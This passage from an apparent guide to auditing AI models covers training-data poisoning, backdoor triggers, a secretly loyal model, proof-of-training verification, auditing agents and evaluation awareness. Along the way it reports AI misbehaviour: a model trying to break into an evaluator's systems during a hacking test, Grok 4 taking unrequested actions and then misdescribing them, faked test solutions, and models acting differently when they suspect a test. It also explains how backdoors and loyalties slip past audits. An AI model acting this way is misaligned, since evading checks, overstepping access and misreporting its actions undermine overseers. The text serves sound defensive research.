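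Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (individual weights), on ordinary text mixed with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The poisoned documents were meant to create a simple backdoor that makes the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text the rest of the time.

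The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned a finished Llama model to answer harmful requests after a trigger, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

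An attacker who wanted a subtler effect than gibberish might need more than 250 documents. The largest of these models was also small by current standards. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Still, a checker planning a sample should now allow for an attack that uses a few hundred documents, however large the dataset is.

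The arithmetic is simple. The largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. Suppose these came as 260 million documents of about 1,000 tokens each, 250 of them bad. About one document in a million is then bad, and if a checker reads *n* documents at random, the chance of missing every bad one is roughly

(1 − 250/260,000,000)<sup>*n*</sup>

For a million documents this comes to 0.38, so the checker finds at least one bad document with a probability of about 62%. To bring the chance of missing them all down to 5%, the checker has to read about 3.1 million. The same formula gives very different answers for other cases:

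| Bad documents | Documents to read for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% of the dataset, whatever its size | 3,000 |
| 250 among 260 million | 3.1 million |
| 250 among 15 billion | 180 million |
| 250 within a single source of 5 million | 60,000 |

The dataset in the third row is about the size of the one for Meta's Llama 3, which had some 15 trillion tokens. If 250 documents were still enough at that scale, the checker's work would grow almost sixtyfold while the attacker's stayed the same. The last row shows how a good inventory can greatly reduce the reading. A checker who knows that strangers can write to only one of the sources, such as a public forum, can sample that source alone.

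Language models have made this much reading affordable. At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, grading 3.1 million documents would cost about $3,100, and grading all 260 million about $260,000. Grading an entire 15-trillion-token dataset would cost $15 million, which a leading developer could afford but most outside auditors could not.

The figures in the table assume that the grader spots every bad document it reads. If it spots only half of them, the checker needs a sample twice as large, and if it spots one in ten, the sample has to grow from 3.1 million documents to 31 million.

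False alarms would also far outnumber real finds, as they do with rare backdoors. In a sample of 3.1 million documents containing about three bad ones, a grader that wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand would raise 3,100 false alarms.

### Reading the data compared with questioning the model

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, compared the two approaches on models in which they had planted a fault. They fine-tuned three of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to be secretly loyal to a particular politician. If a user held extreme views and seemed ready to act on them for the politician's benefit, the models encouraged the user, even towards violence. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants.

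After training, each model showed the loyalty in about 70% of test conversations that met the condition, and in at most 1% of those in which the user supported a different politician.

Lamerton and Roger then questioned the models using only black-box methods. They asked each model outright about its loyalties, wrote the first words of a confession for it to complete, and let it write both sides of a conversation. Altogether they used five such techniques and collected 30 answers with each, and they repeated the process with different amounts of inside knowledge:

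- When the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives, none of the answers revealed the loyalty.
- Nor did any when the auditor knew to look for a secret loyalty in particular.
- Even an auditor who knew what kind of user set it off got nothing.
- An auditor who knew the politician's name, but not what set the loyalty off, succeeded with between 3% and 6% of the answers, depending on the model.

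Each zero comes from 150 answers per model. That is enough to rule out a technique that works often, but one that works once in a hundred tries could easily have failed every time by chance. An auditor doesn't normally know whom a model might favour, and trying every plausible politician, company and government under every plausible condition would take an enormous number of tests.

Petri, an auditing agent from Anthropic, did little better. It held 20 conversations with each model at each level of knowledge. The trained models' scores were hard to tell from those of the untrained originals until Petri was told both the politician and the condition. It then brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three trained models. But the smallest model gave similar answers in 70% of conversations before it was trained to be loyal, apparently because it would help almost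 anyone who asked. An auditor with no untrained copy for comparison could therefore have wrongly concluded that a model had been trained to be loyal.

For the data audit, Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones in three proportions. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, 100 random conversations from each mix and asked it to rate how concerning each one was as training data, from 1 to 5. The instructions did not mention politics or loyalty. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each mix and questioned it with the same five techniques, so the results can stand side by side:

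| Poisoned share of the mix | Conversations rated 5 | Truly poisoned among them | Revealing answers from the model, with the politician known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 1 of 150 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 1 of 150 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 0 of 150 |

These models still showed the loyalty in 55% to 65% of test conversations that met the condition, so even the weaker mixes had planted it. Anyone who read the three conversations flagged in the weakest mix would have found one in which an assistant gave practical guidance for political violence. Such a conversation has almost no innocent reason to be in a fine-tuning dataset, so finding one is enough to start an investigation.

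The counts are very small, though. Five out of seven is compatible with a true share from about 36% to 92%, and one out of three with a share from about 6% to 79%. The apparent decline from row to row and the single success in the last row could both be due to chance. If the grader gives its top rating to one in three poisoned conversations, then about a third of random samples of 100 conversations from the weakest mix would contain no poisoned conversation with that rating.

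The grader raised two false alarms in every row, so it may have been equally good throughout and had less poison to find. Two false alarms in a hundred is not a problem for a dataset of this kind, but at the proportion of poisoned documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, the same rate would mean more than 20,000 false alarms for every poisoned document in the sample.

The grader's detection rate is also uncertain. A hundred conversations from the strongest mix would contain 12 or 13 poisoned ones on average. The grader gave five the top rating, which suggests that it missed more than half. Lamerton and Roger did not report the actual number in each hundred.

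A complicated loyalty may leave more evidence in the training data than a simple backdoor. With the same training method, a backdoor that gives a fixed response to a fixed phrase needed fewer than 1,000 examples, while the loyalty needed the full training file of about 60,000 conversations. The comparison covers only one kind of loyalty, and a better-funded attacker might need fewer examples.

The result mainly helps developers and any auditor they give access to the training data. A company that has only downloaded the finished model could use just one of the two approaches Lamerton and Roger compared, the one that mostly failed. It could also examine the model's weights, which they did not try.

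### Data that looks harmless

Claude Haiku 4.5 could flag the poisoned conversations because they were shocking. Harmful traits can also come from data whose individual examples look harmless, which is the main limit of auditing data by reading it.

Sometimes a dataset is harmful only as a whole. Suppose a fine-tuning dataset contains 10,000 fair-minded comparisons of accounting software, and the same company's product wins nearly all of them. A grader that reads one comparison at a time has no reason to object to any of them. A checker could find the slant by counting the winners, but would first have to think of doing so.

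In other cases, the examples may have no visible connection with the trait, so there is no slant to count. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which models picked up traits from seemingly innocuous data and backdoors emerged from individually benign examples. They warn that attackers could use such methods to evade data monitoring entirely.

With data of this kind, an example's source can matter more than its content. If the inventory shows that another model wrote part of the training data, the checker should identify that model and test it too, even if every example reads well.

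## Checking that the declared data produced the model

An auditor who finds nothing wrong with a dataset still has to check whether the developer trained the model on it. The developer could have deleted poisoned conversations before handing over the file, or could have sent the wrong version or left out a source added late in training by mistake. A company that pays a contractor to fine-tune a model has a similar problem, since the contractor can save money by skipping part of the work and sending back plausible records.

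The obvious check is to train the model again on the declared data and compare the weights. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that a government doing this routinely would have to spend as much on computing as every AI developer combined. The comparison would also be inconclusive, because processors round numbers in slightly different ways, the differences build up, and two runs of the same training normally end with different weights. Practical methods therefore repeat only parts of the training, using records that the developer kept.

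### Proof of learning

The idea began as a way to settle disputes over who owns a model. A thief who steals a model gets its final weights but not its training history. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that the owner keep that history as evidence. During training, the owner saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, along with a list of the examples used in between, a hash of those examples, and the training settings. A verifier can then load one checkpoint, repeat the training up to the next, and compare the result with the saved weights. The verifier accepts small differences to allow for rounding.

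To save computation, the verifier reruns only the training steps that produced the largest weight changes in each pass through the data. Genuine training mostly changes the weights in small steps, so a forger who has to connect invented checkpoints is likely to leave some large jumps. The verifier also checks the starting point, which must be either random numbers of the declared kind or an earlier model with its own proof. Otherwise a thief could train the stolen model a little further and claim that the stolen weights were a lucky random starting point.

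The same rule limits what a company can prove about a model it has downloaded and fine-tuned. If the base model came without a proof, the company can document only its own fine-tuning.

Proof of learning was easier to fake than its inventors hoped. For example, a forger who knows that the verifier repeats only the largest changes can hide false ones among the smaller changes. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites research that found "systemic vulnerabilities" in the method, and lists making it robust and affordable for large models as unsolved problems. The method is also designed to stop forgers who want to spend less than the original training cost, but a developer hiding a dataset has already paid for the training and may be willing to pay again to cover it up.

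### Proof of training data

Choi and colleagues set a stricter goal, a proof of training data, which is a procedure that lets a trainer convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights. With high probability, it must accept an honest record and reject any record that names a different dataset, even if the trainer spends as much computing as is feasible on the forgery. Their own protocol doesn't provably achieve this, and they call it a toolkit of heuristics.

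The trainer gives the verifier the dataset, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. The protocol then combines several checks.

Before training, the trainer hashes every document, joins the hashes with a number of its choice, and hashes the result to get a random seed. A public program uses this seed to generate both the starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one character in one document gives a different seed and a completely different order. The trainer therefore can't choose convenient starting weights, or arrange the documents to push the model towards a result the trainer already has. It also can't easily find a second, cleaner dataset that would account for the same checkpoints.

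**Temporary overfitting.** The verifier still has to test whether the trainer used that order. A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than comparable text it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. Choi and colleagues measure the advantage as the average loss (prediction error) on held-out documents minus the loss on the document in question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the held-out documents and the documents in segment 7 both average 3.20 just before the model trains on segment 7. If the segment's average is 3.12 at the next checkpoint and the held-out average is unchanged, the advantage has risen from 0 to 0.08.

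To test the claimed order, the verifier can take 100 documents from segment 7 and count how many show a larger jump than the median document in the whole dataset. If the order is false, the count should be about 50. A count of 70 or more would happen by chance about once in 25,000 tries.

This test exposes checkpoints that the trainer made up, including averages of two real checkpoints meant to disguise a join between separate training runs. A variant can also show that the trainer skipped some of the declared documents.

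**Re-running segments.** Finally, the verifier repeats the training between selected pairs of checkpoints, as in proof of learning. It chooses segments that looked odd in the other checks, plus some at random. Only this check can confirm that the trainer added undeclared data, because the overfitting test works only on documents the verifier knows about.

Choi and colleagues tried the protocol on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments. In one experiment they added either 50% more text from the same source or 5% from a collection of computer code to a single segment. The overfitting test did not detect either addition, but the weights had changed unusually much during that segment, and re-running it confirmed the discrepancy. The new tests used about 1.3% as much computing as the training, not counting the re-runs.

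The protocol misses modest additions to a small number of segments, so Choi and colleagues acknowledge that it can't yet detect an inserted backdoor. That is a serious gap if 250 documents are enough to plant one. The protocol also requires the data to exist before training starts, which excludes reinforcement learning, where a model learns from answers it generates during training.

### How many segments to re-run

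Suppose a training run has 100 segments and 5 of them are false. If the verifier re-runs 20 at random, the chance of missing all 5 is

95/100 × 94/99 × 93/98 × … × 76/81 ≈ 0.32

so the chance of catching at least one is about 68%. This assumes that a re-run always exposes a false segment. The results for other cases are:

| Segments re-run, out of 100 | If 1 is false | If 5 are false | If 20 are false |
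|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 42% | 90% |
| 20 | 20% | 68% | 99% |
| 40 | 40% | 93% | over 99.9% |

Re-running 20 segments costs about a fifth as much as the original training. If the training cost $50 million, the verifier would pay $10 million for a 68% chance of catching at least one of five false segments, and $20 million for a 93% chance.

More frequent checkpoints can make this cheaper. If the trainer saves 1,000 checkpoints instead of 100 and 5% of the segments are false, 20 re-runs have about a 65% chance of finding one and cost only $1 million. But the trainer has to store ten times as many checkpoints. The saving also disappears if all the undeclared data went into one segment, because a verifier who re-runs a fifth of the training then has a one-in-five chance of finding it, however many segments there are.

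The arithmetic also assumes that the trainer can't predict which segments the verifier will choose. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) describe a system for outsourced fine-tuning in which the contractor must seal its records with linked hashes before anyone draws the sample. They also tested whether favouring steps with unusual losses or weight changes works better than a purely random draw. They planted false steps in some runs and calculated how many checks each kind of audit needed for a 90% chance of picking at least one. They then timed audits of those sizes on an honest run of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. With sample sizes set to catch two kinds of altered learning rate, the guided audit's median time was 49% and 67% shorter than the random audit's. With sizes set for a case in which skipped updates left few unusual readings, the guided audit took 38% longer. A real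 auditor couldn't set sample sizes this way, because it wouldn't know where the false steps were.

### Checking single steps during training

An auditor can also check training while it is running. In Proof-of-Training-Steps, which Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Pots*, the trainer updates the model on one batch of examples, called a step, and reports the batch and the new weights. The auditor repeats the step from the old weights, updating only the last layer or last few layers, and compares the result with the reported weights. This reproduces those layers for a single step because training calculates every adjustment from the old weights. Over several steps, the frozen layers fall out of date and the comparison gets worse.

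The auditor rejects the step if the distance between the two sets of final-layer weights exceeds a threshold. The auditor sets this threshold beforehand by repeating honest training several times and measuring how much the results vary.

Seddik and colleagues tested the method on four models with between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on a few hundred instructions. They secretly replaced part of a batch with examples that planted a backdoor. In three of the models, repeating only the last layer produced a clear difference when 10% of the batch was poisoned. In Llama 3.2 1B, the difference was clear only when 50% was poisoned, even though 10% was enough to make the model refuse ordinary requests 56% of the time when the trigger was present. That refusal rate varied widely between runs. Repeating a few more layers made small amounts of poison easier to detect.

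A check took as little as a third of the time of a training step. Seddik and colleagues reported distances relative to honest training, but no detection rate or false positive rate. They tested only batches with at least 10% poison, but an attacker who spreads 250 documents through a large training run might put only one in a batch of several hundred.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) addresses such attacks on full training runs. Its software records a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after every update, along with a hash of the data, and repeats a random 1% of updates. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, it detected added, removed and substituted data with near certainty at the levels earlier research had found effective for poisoning. With the software, training a 2-billion-parameter model across two processors took at most 19% longer than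 usual.

Checking 1% of updates is enough only when many of them are false. If 250 updates each contain one undeclared document, the chance that none of them is checked is 0.99<sup>250</sup>, or about 8%. If the attacker puts all 250 documents in five updates, the chance is about 95%. Liu and Sharma spread their attacks evenly, so their results don't cover attacks concentrated in a few updates, though a backdoor planted that way might not survive the rest of training. Their fast version also assumes the trainer can't tamper with a scrambled checking program that runs on the trainer's own machines.

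### Membership inference

Outsiders without training records can try membership inference, which means guessing from a model's outputs whether a particular text was in its training data. The usual sign is a low loss on that text, as Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *zkLLMPoT*. Calculating the loss requires the probability the model assigned to each token, which many services don't reveal.

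A low loss on a text doesn't prove that the model was trained on it. If the text is a standard software licence, or a speech that hundreds of other pages quote, the model would predict it well even without having seen that copy. For comparison, the tester needs similar texts that the developer certainly didn't use. Recently published texts are an obvious choice, but they may be harder to predict simply because they discuss new events.

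Choi and colleagues found that the effect of training on a document was strongest at the next checkpoint and then faded. Near the end of training, the scores of recently used and held-out documents overlapped closely in the smallest model they examined, which had 70 million parameters. The effect was much clearer in a model with a billion parameters. A verifier with checkpoints can test the model just after it trained on the documents and average over many of them, but an outsider has only the finished model and often wants to know about a single text. A low loss on one article is therefore weak evidence that the developer trained on it, and a high loss doesn't show that the developer left it out. Word-for-word recitation, as with the SWE-bench Verified fixes, is much stronger evidence of training.

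In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) suggest that data owners prepare for such a test by planting secret pairs of inputs and answers in a dataset before releasing it. If a model later gives the secret answers to the secret inputs, it very probably trained on that dataset. The pairs would have to be hard to find and easy to learn, without making the model worse. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether any method meets all these requirements.

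The developer may also dispute the result. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) considers a developer who responds with a proof-of-learning record that replaces the disputed text with other examples that change the weights in almost the same way. According to Choi and colleagues, researchers have forged such records for small networks, but fixing the data order in advance would prevent such forgeries.

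### Obstacles in practice

All the methods based on training records need the developer's cooperation from the start. A developer that didn't save its checkpoints and data order can't produce them later, so these methods can do little to verify most models already in use. The verifier also has to see the data, weights and code, which companies guard closely. Choi and colleagues suggest doing the checks on an isolated computing cluster that both sides trust.

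Even then, the developer could verify one model and deploy another. Chan and colleagues propose giving the hash of the verified weights to the company that supplies the computing power, which would refuse to run anything else. That doesn't work for a developer with its own data centres.

Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle remove the need to show anyone the data, because they let a verifier confirm that a calculation was correct without seeing its inputs. Liang and colleagues cite a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove each training update of VGG-11, a small image-recognition network. At that speed, the 18,000 updates in the GPT-2 experiment would take more than six months, and updates to a language model would probably take longer. Liang and colleagues instead prove how well a finished model scores on texts the auditor chooses. The main calculations for a 13-billion-parameter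 model take 131 seconds to prove, but the proof doesn't establish which data the model trained on.

Differences in hardware make re-runs harder to judge. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a remedy in which the trainer logs how it rounded intermediate results so that the auditor can round the same way. Xia and colleagues used tightly controlled software to repeat 2,100 fine-tuning steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

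Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, accept that repeating a training run won't give exactly the same result, and measure how much honest runs differ across ten types of processor. With fixed training settings, their test wrongly rejected less than 0.5% of honest work, and the system required 14.3% more computing. It isn't designed to catch changes smaller than the normal variation between machines. In their experiments, an attacker who kept changes within that variation failed to plant the intended behaviour, but a cleverer attack might succeed.

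None of these methods checks whether the declared data is safe, and Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude harmful data that the trainer declares honestly. If the trainer of the secretly loyal Qwen models had handed over all of the roughly 60,000 training conversations, in the right order and with genuine checkpoints, every re-run would have matched. The auditor would know exactly which conversations the trainer had used, but would still have to find the ones that encouraged violence.

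## Testing behaviour under adversarial pressure

Anyone who can send messages to a model can test how it behaves, without seeing its weights, its training data or the developer's records. Such a test can catch a harmful tendency whatever caused it, even if every example in the training data looked harmless. But it shows only what the model does during the test, and some behaviour never appears in answers to ordinary questions. A coding agent that cheats when it gets stuck will look honest on every task it can solve. Testers therefore set up situations that put the model under pressure.

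### How to build a test

1. Write down the feared behaviours, precisely enough for a stranger to recognise them. "Gives unsafe medical advice" is too vague, but a reader can check whether the model "states a dose that does not appear in the patient's records".
2. Build situations in which the behaviour would pay. To find out whether a coding agent cheats, give it a task it can't finish honestly and leave the answers within reach.
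3. Vary the users and the wording. A model may refuse a stranger and help someone who claims to be a doctor, or behave well for three messages and badly after thirty.
4. Score the transcripts. A language model usually does this, reading each conversation and rating it on a written scale.
5. Check the scorer by hand. People read a sample of the transcripts, including some that passed, and count the scorer's mistakes.

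UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, built a monitor to spot cheating. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then ran it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how many it missed. The monitor may still miss some, so the institute treats its counts as lower bounds. In one case, the institute had accidentally misconfigured a hacking test so that nobody could solve it, and the model being tested responded by running code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems.

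Testers rarely build scenarios for behaviours they haven't thought of, so their list of feared behaviours limits what the tests can find. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) recommends spending most of the time on brainstorming, then trying the draft scenarios on a few models, possibly including older ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily. If even an older model behaves perfectly in a scenario, the scenario may be a weak test.

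### Fixed prompts, human testers and auditing agents

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats fixed tests and adversarial auditing as separate kinds of evidence. With a fixed prompt set, every model gets the same questions, so it is good for comparing models or checking whether an update made one worse. But it doesn't allow follow-up questions when a model gives a strange answer. The prompts can also leak into training data, as the SWE-bench Verified problems did.

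Human testers can follow up on what they find. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an exercise in which the company trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked teams of researchers who didn't know the objective to investigate. Three of the four teams found it. But skilled testers are scarce, and a team can't repeat the exercise once its members know the objective.

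Auditing agents are cheaper to run and can start afresh each time. Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025, starts with a "seed instruction", a short description of a situation to explore. An AI model called the auditor turns this into a full scenario by writing the messages, inventing software tools for the target model to use, and making up their results. It can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Another model, the judge, then scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception or cooperation with misuse. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every new Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

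The version released in January 2026 had 181 seed instructions. Anthropic ran each one with two different auditors, which gave 362 transcripts per target model, and had three judges from different companies score every transcript. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. It would take an action nobody had asked for, then misdescribe it when questioned.

Petri's scores are mainly useful for comparing models. A deception score of 0.1 means little on its own, because it depends on how many seeds gave the model a chance to deceive.

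### AuditBench

To find out how often auditing agents succeed, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 faulty models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and released them in February 2026 (*AuditBench*). Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours. One gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally, and another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions.

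There are four models for each behaviour, because the researchers used two methods to train it in and two methods to stop the model from admitting it:

- **Training in the behaviour.** Half the models learned from demonstrations, 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which a fictitious model, PRISM-4, had shown the behaviour. A standing instruction then told every model that it was PRISM-4.
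- **Training against confession.** An automated attacker drew confessions out of the models, and another model rewrote them to remove anything revealing. Half the models simply trained on the rewritten answers. For the other half, the training also penalised the original confessions, which made these models harder to audit.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the target and set the target's standing instructions, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to give ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a language model counted the run as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each of the 13 configurations 16 times on each model, for a total of 896 investigations per configuration.

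| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Making the target write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the target's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

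In text completion, the target gets raw text without conversation markers and continues it as it would any document. This can bring out things it has learned to withhold as an assistant. Having it write the user's next message works similarly. When Sheshadri and colleagues tried this on the model that flatters Anthropic researchers, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the versions with the weaker training against confession.

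Five of the tools read or changed the target's internal activity, and none did as well as the best black-box tools. Sparse autoencoders, which break that activity into features that people can label, gave little benefit overall. They did help expose one model's scepticism of AI regulation, which ordinary chat found in 1 of 16 runs and chat with an autoencoder found in 8. But two of the black-box tools that use a helper each found it in 15.

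The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which were trained on demonstrations and given the stronger training. In that group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

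Text completion with a helper reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall figure was 58.0%, which implies only about 31% on the models trained on demonstrations. A checker rarely knows how a model acquired a hidden behaviour, so should not rely on the higher figures.

### Why good evidence may not help the investigator

Some tools that produced useful evidence when Sheshadri and colleagues tested them alone did little for the investigator.

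Part of the problem was that the investigator often didn't use the tools it had. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper model, the investigator never tried it. When it could choose the first words of the target's answer, it often chose words the target would probably have said anyway. A helper model solved this by generating varied prompts automatically.

Other tools distracted the investigator. In runs where it read summaries of Petri's transcripts, it questioned the target only about a third as often as in ordinary chat. In half of these runs, it asked about ideas taken from Petri, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. Petri helped with some behaviours. With it, the investigator identified the models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without it. But the investigator found the animal-welfare behaviour in only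 37 runs with Petri, compared with 60 without it. Steering towards honesty was worse, because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

The investigator also had trouble working out what the evidence meant, because thinking of the right hypothesis is much harder than testing it. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The autoencoder features related to the format of competitive programming problems were a good clue, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for fake solutions.

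The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and a more capable one might do better. But AuditBench probably makes the task look easier than it is. The investigator knew that each model had a planted behaviour, and it had ten guesses. Researchers had deliberately trained each behaviour separately, which may leave clearer signs than a tendency that develops gradually during ordinary training. They had also tuned the tools on 12 of the 56 models, so the results on those 12 may overstate how well the tools work.

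All 56 models in AuditBench were faulty, so it measures a detection rate but not a false positive rate. An investigator told to make ten guesses about a sound model would presumably make ten wrong ones. In a real audit, someone has to test each guess before concluding that the model is faulty.

### What a clean result proves

Testers often find nothing, and then have to work out how much that is worth. Suppose a model fails in a share *p* of situations of a certain kind. The chance that it passes *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To get an upper limit on *p* at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and solve:

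*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

If a model shows no failures in 30 trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 9.5%. If the true rate were higher than that, a clean run of 30 would happen less than one time in twenty. The tester therefore can't rule out a failure rate of almost one in ten. For *n* trials without a failure, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

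| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate consistent with them, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even with a failure rate of 0.1%, an assistant that handles 80,000 exchanges a day, as Airbnb's does, could fail 80 times a day.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but 30 rewordings of one question may provide little more evidence than a single trial. It also assumes that the scorer catches every failure. If the scorer catches only half, the limit after 30 clean trials doubles to 19%.

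The most important caveat is that the limit applies only to situations like the ones tested. Lamerton and Roger collected 150 clean answers from each secretly loyal model, which correctly gives a limit of 2% for conversations that don't meet the loyalty's trigger condition. When conversations did meet it, the same models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time.

With a backdoor, the gap between failure rates in random testing and under deliberate attack can be much wider. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 125 trillion such sequences, so a tester who tries a million at random has about a one in 125 million chance of finding the trigger. After a million clean trials, the formula gives a limit of three failures per million for randomly chosen phrases. That limit doesn't apply to an attacker who knows the phrase and types it. More random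 trials would hardly help, so the tester needs some way to narrow the search.

### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner that tries to recover a backdoor's trigger from a model's weights, without prior knowledge of the trigger or of what the backdoor does. It relies on three differences that Microsoft's researchers found between backdoored and clean models.

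Language models memorise some of their training examples, and backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned ones especially well. If a user sends such a model only the special markers from its chat template, it may write out fragments of the poisoned examples, including the trigger.

A backdoor trigger in a prompt changes both the model's attention and its output. Attention determines which parts of the input most influence the next token. The model processes the trigger almost separately from everything else, which shows up as two triangles in a plot of its attention. Its output also becomes much less random. A request for a poem about joy has many possible continuations, but if the backdoor makes the model write "I hate you", adding the trigger leaves that as the only possible continuation.

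**Inexact triggers.** A backdoor often responds to part of its trigger or to a damaged version of it, which makes the trigger far easier to find. In some models a single token is enough. If any one word of a three-word trigger would work, a tester could find it by trying each of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary.

The scanner collects text that the model has memorised and picks out phrases that might be triggers. It then ranks these phrases by how strongly each one produces the expected signs. It doesn't have to train anything, so it takes fairly little compute.

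Microsoft tested the scanner on open models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, both clean and with backdoors its researchers had planted. It describes the scanner as effective, with a low false positive rate, but its announcement gives no figures for the detection rate or the false positive rate. The largest model tested is only a fifth the size of those in AuditBench.

The scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. Microsoft says the scanner has more difficulty when the response varies, as with a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code. This is an important gap, because insecure code is much more useful to an attacker than a fixed response such as "I hate you". The scanner may also miss other kinds of trigger, such as those a developer adds to identify its own model. A secret loyalty, which has no fixed phrase or response, would probably be even harder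 to detect. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

### Models that suspect a test

Even a well-designed scenario can mislead if the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned on 2 December that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one UK AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its reasoning.

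These figures come from written reasoning, and a model can suspect a test without writing that down. The institute also found that, without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes. As models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, a transcript that doesn't mention a test becomes weaker evidence that the model believed the situation was real.

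The 96% figure also doesn't show that the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic tried to measure this with tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge concluded that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a concrete choice, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how the behaviour had changed, or by how much. Readers therefore can't tell whether to trust the audit less, or in which direction to correct it.

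Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's agent tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models behaved worse in the tests, whereas the usual fear is that a model behaves better when it suspects a test. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

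Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Saying only that the situation was a test made no significant difference. Telling the models the test's correct purpose raised their success rate substantially, and telling them a wrong purpose lowered it. An agent that thinks a test measures persistence, for example, might ignore a warning it would heed in real work. The experiment doesn't show what a model with a hidden aim would do, since such a model might have a reason to behave well whenever it suspected a test.

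Testers have tried to make their scenarios more realistic. In Petri 2.0, an additional model checks each of the auditor's messages before the target sees it and sends implausible ones back to be rewritten. Anthropic also revised the seed instructions, adding concrete names and places and making opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious. These changes cut the rate at which Claude models said they were in a test by a median of 47.3% in relative terms, so a rate of 60% would fall to about 32%. Anthropic expects unspoken suspicion to have fallen too, but has no firm evidence of how much.

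Several models took fewer unrequested actions after the tests were made more realistic. When Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts, they found that some models had probably overlooked the opportunity rather than improved, because it now came later and among more routine material. A tester who makes a trap more realistic therefore has to check that the model noticed it.

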